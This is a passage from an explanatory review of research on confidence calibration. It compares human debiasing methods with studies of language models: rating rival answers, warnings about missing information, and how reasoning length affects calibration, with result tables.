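A student who rates collision 80 and liability 40 has a confidence of 67 percent. If she rates collision 80 and comprehensive 10, her confidence is 89 percent, so the formula can raise a rating as well as lower it.

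Separate ratings reduced overconfidence without significantly changing accuracy. They also made confidence depend more on how plausible the wrong option was. Replacing a plausible wrong option with an implausible one raised accuracy by about 0.7 standard deviations in both formats, but it raised confidence by 0.15 standard deviations in the usual format and 0.67 with separate ratings. A general hint to be less sure wouldn't produce this difference.

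A second experiment, with 141 students, added a group who wrote an explanation of why each option might be true before rating it. This group was the least overconfident, and even became underconfident on some questions. Their confidence also responded most to the wrong option, but this time the differences between groups weren't significant. The reduction in overconfidence is therefore better established than the improved sensitivity.

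### The opposite and the unknown

Psychologists have developed two other instructions for making people doubt their conclusions. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested one of them, "considering the opposite," in 1984. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Normally, both sides rate the study they agree with as better and become more convinced of their view. Asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite prevented this, but asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't. The experiment measured how people evaluate evidence, not whether their probabilities were calibrated.

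In 2017, Daniel Walters and colleagues had people list what they didn't know before stating their confidence in answers to trivia questions. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did. It lowered confidence on topics where people had been overconfident, but not where they were well calibrated or underconfident. This is evidence that the exercise didn't merely hint that people should give lower numbers, since such a hint should have lowered confidence on every topic.

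Considering the opposite and listing unknowns involve looking for different things. Suppose someone thinks one city is larger than another. To consider the opposite, she needs a reason to think the other city is larger, such as its big port. If she knows nothing about that city, she may find no reason and feel reassured. To list unknowns, she can write that she has never seen a population figure for either city. This doesn't favour either answer, so it should move her confidence towards 50 percent, whereas a good argument for the other city might change her mind.

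### Having a model rate rival answers

The closest equivalent of Sieck's method for language models comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. Their model answers a question, generates rival answers and rates each one in a separate prompt. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1990. The correction uses the total:

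adjusted confidence = confidence in own answer ÷ (total confidence in own answer and rivals, or 1 if the total is lower)

Here the total is 1.2, so the adjusted confidence is 50 percent. A small second model checks that the rivals contradict the answer and aren't rewordings of one another.

The table compares this with two other methods. The usual method has the model judge only its own answer. The other has it list several guesses in a single reply and give each a percentage. A lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better.

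| Questions and model | ECE (points): own answer only | ECE: rivals rated separately | ECE: rivals in one reply | AUROC: own answer only | AUROC: rivals rated separately | AUROC: rivals in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | 24 | 17 | 34 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39 | 8 | 54 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 17 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
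| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B | 30 | 22 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 55 | 16 | 34 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 11 | 54 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Rating rival answers separately improved both ECE and AUROC in all six cases and left accuracy unchanged, because the correction doesn't alter the answers. The formula can only lower confidence. That could explain the lower ECE but not the higher AUROC, so the rivals' ratings must have added information about which answers to doubt. When Qwen3 8B rated ten candidate answers to each question, its total confidence was higher on average for questions it had got wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is given.

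Listing the rivals in one reply worked much less well. It increased ECE in three of the six cases and reduced AUROC in five. A model that writes all its percentages together can make them add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency that the other method uses. But part of the difference may come from the type of measurement, since the other two methods used P(True) and this one used written percentages.

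The rivals also have to differ in meaning from the answer. Without the check for rewordings, Qwen3 8B's ECE was 36 points, worse than the 24 points it had with no rivals. When a rival only rewords the answer, the model rightly accepts both, and the formula lowers its confidence when it shouldn't.

There is less evidence about asking models for counterarguments. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) tested several kinds of added query, including one based on a counterargument, when GPT-3.5 classified faulty arguments. Ranking the queries improved calibration more than any single query did, so the gain can't be credited to counterarguments alone.

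### Telling a model that information is missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested how five models respond to missing information, using 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings to the questions. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows percentages.

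| Model | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence with right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 80 | 19 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 90 | 38 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 86 | 37 | 87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 | 90 | 16 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 97 | 24 | 100 |

The warnings lowered confidence by one to four points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this as a failure to account for uncertainty. But the researchers hadn't removed anything from these questions, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model would have been right to ignore the warning. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so it had no reason to lower its figures. The result is more damaging for Mistral, which was about 98 percent confident and got half the questions right.

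Removing the correct answer is a harder test. No model chose the "insufficient information" option more than 38 percent of the time, and GPT-5 and Llama chose it less often than the 25 percent expected by chance. The wording of that option may partly explain this, since a doctor who knows the right treatment but doesn't see it listed has enough information and would look for "none of these". Even so, the models should have been less sure of whatever they chose. GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, while Llama's rose.

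Neither experiment asked the models to work out what was missing. Walters and colleagues had people do this themselves, which may matter more than giving them a general warning.

### Longer reasoning as a form of reflection

A reasoning model could look for reasons against its answer as it works through a problem at length, even if nobody asks it to. Michael and colleagues found that confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in chat models, and they suggest that reflection may be the cause. However, the models they compared also differ in size and training.

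*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four underlying models. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57 percent right and its ordinary counterpart got 64 percent, but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (21 points against 25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

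Training still differs within most of these pairs. The exception is Qwen3, a single model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Yoon and colleagues report that switching reasoning on reduced Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 21 points to 6. But the figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in all 16 entries of the paper's two main tables. One set is probably a copying error, so this comparison isn't reliable.

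Their more useful evidence comes from stopping models partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer and a confidence figure. In one case, the model answered Cleisthenes, an Athenian statesman, every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again once it had rejected Pericles. Reasoning models became better calibrated as they went on, while ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing the passages in which a model explored alternatives or reconsidered its steps made calibration significantly worse. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

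Other researchers have found that more reasoning makes confidence less well calibrated. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether the reports' authors had labeled each one as having low, medium, high or very high confidence.

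| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7 |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 | 45.0 |
| 768 | 35.7 |
| 24,576, the maximum | 41.7 |

As the budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, the model's average rating of the statements went from 6 percent too high to 21 percent too high. The model made a similar error when guessing how sure cancer experts were that various substances cause cancer.

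In this study, "overconfidence" means rating a statement as more certain than the experts did. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model how sure it was of its guesses, so the results don't show that longer reasoning made it overrate its own answers. Giving the model a search engine raised its accuracy to 88 percent. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to better evidence, but the climate reports print the label immediately after each statement, so the model may just have found the label.

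*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also varied the reasoning effort of individual models and found no consistent gain. Across nine reasoning models, higher effort produced wider ranges relative to the estimates, but the ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often. The effect on error varied by model. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71 percent of the true value at low effort to 37 percent at high effort, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 90 percent. On 89 percent of the questions at low effort, one DeepSeek model used up its allowance before answering. The questions it did answer tended to be easier, which made low effort look better than it was.

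### What the extra text argues for

These findings can be consistent if longer reasoning sometimes tests an answer and sometimes only defends it. For example, a model's first answer to a two-option question might have a 60 percent chance of being right. If arguments point to the truth two thirds of the time, a model that searches fairly should double the odds of its answer for each supporting argument and halve them for each opposing one. The table compares two models. The first weighs whatever arguments it finds and switches answers when its confidence drops below 50 percent. The second writes only supporting arguments but treats them as though it had searched fairly.

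| Arguments written | Only supporting: confidence (%) | Only supporting: correct (%) | For and against: confidence (%) | For and against: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One | 75 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| Three | 92 | 60 | 74 | 74 |

More reasoning makes the even-handed model more accurate and keeps it calibrated, but makes the one-sided model 32 points overconfident after three arguments, even if every argument is sound.

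Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that once a model has hinted at an answer, it becomes more likely to write further support for it. Their experiment provides little evidence for this. It used 47 trick questions and one small model, whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 10 points with a light reasoning budget to 1.5 with a heavy one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also report overconfidence of more than 25 points at every budget, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

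*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) offers better evidence that one-sided text worsens calibration. A model's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher when it judged its answer alongside its own explanation than when it saw only the letter of the chosen option. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, writing one supporting reason made almost no difference to people, presumably because they had already thought of it.

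The tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. On a trivia question, a model can recall a rival answer and find a fact that rules it out. It can't work out by reasoning alone which label a panel of climate scientists chose, or how many Americans gave a certain survey answer. If it lacks the relevant facts, writing more can only make its guess sound better supported. A larger budget also only lets a model write more and doesn't determine what it writes.

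A version of Koriat and colleagues' second experiment could separate these explanations. One model would write equally long passages for its answer, against it, or on both sides, and then state its confidence. As with calibration training, the test would need to include easy questions.
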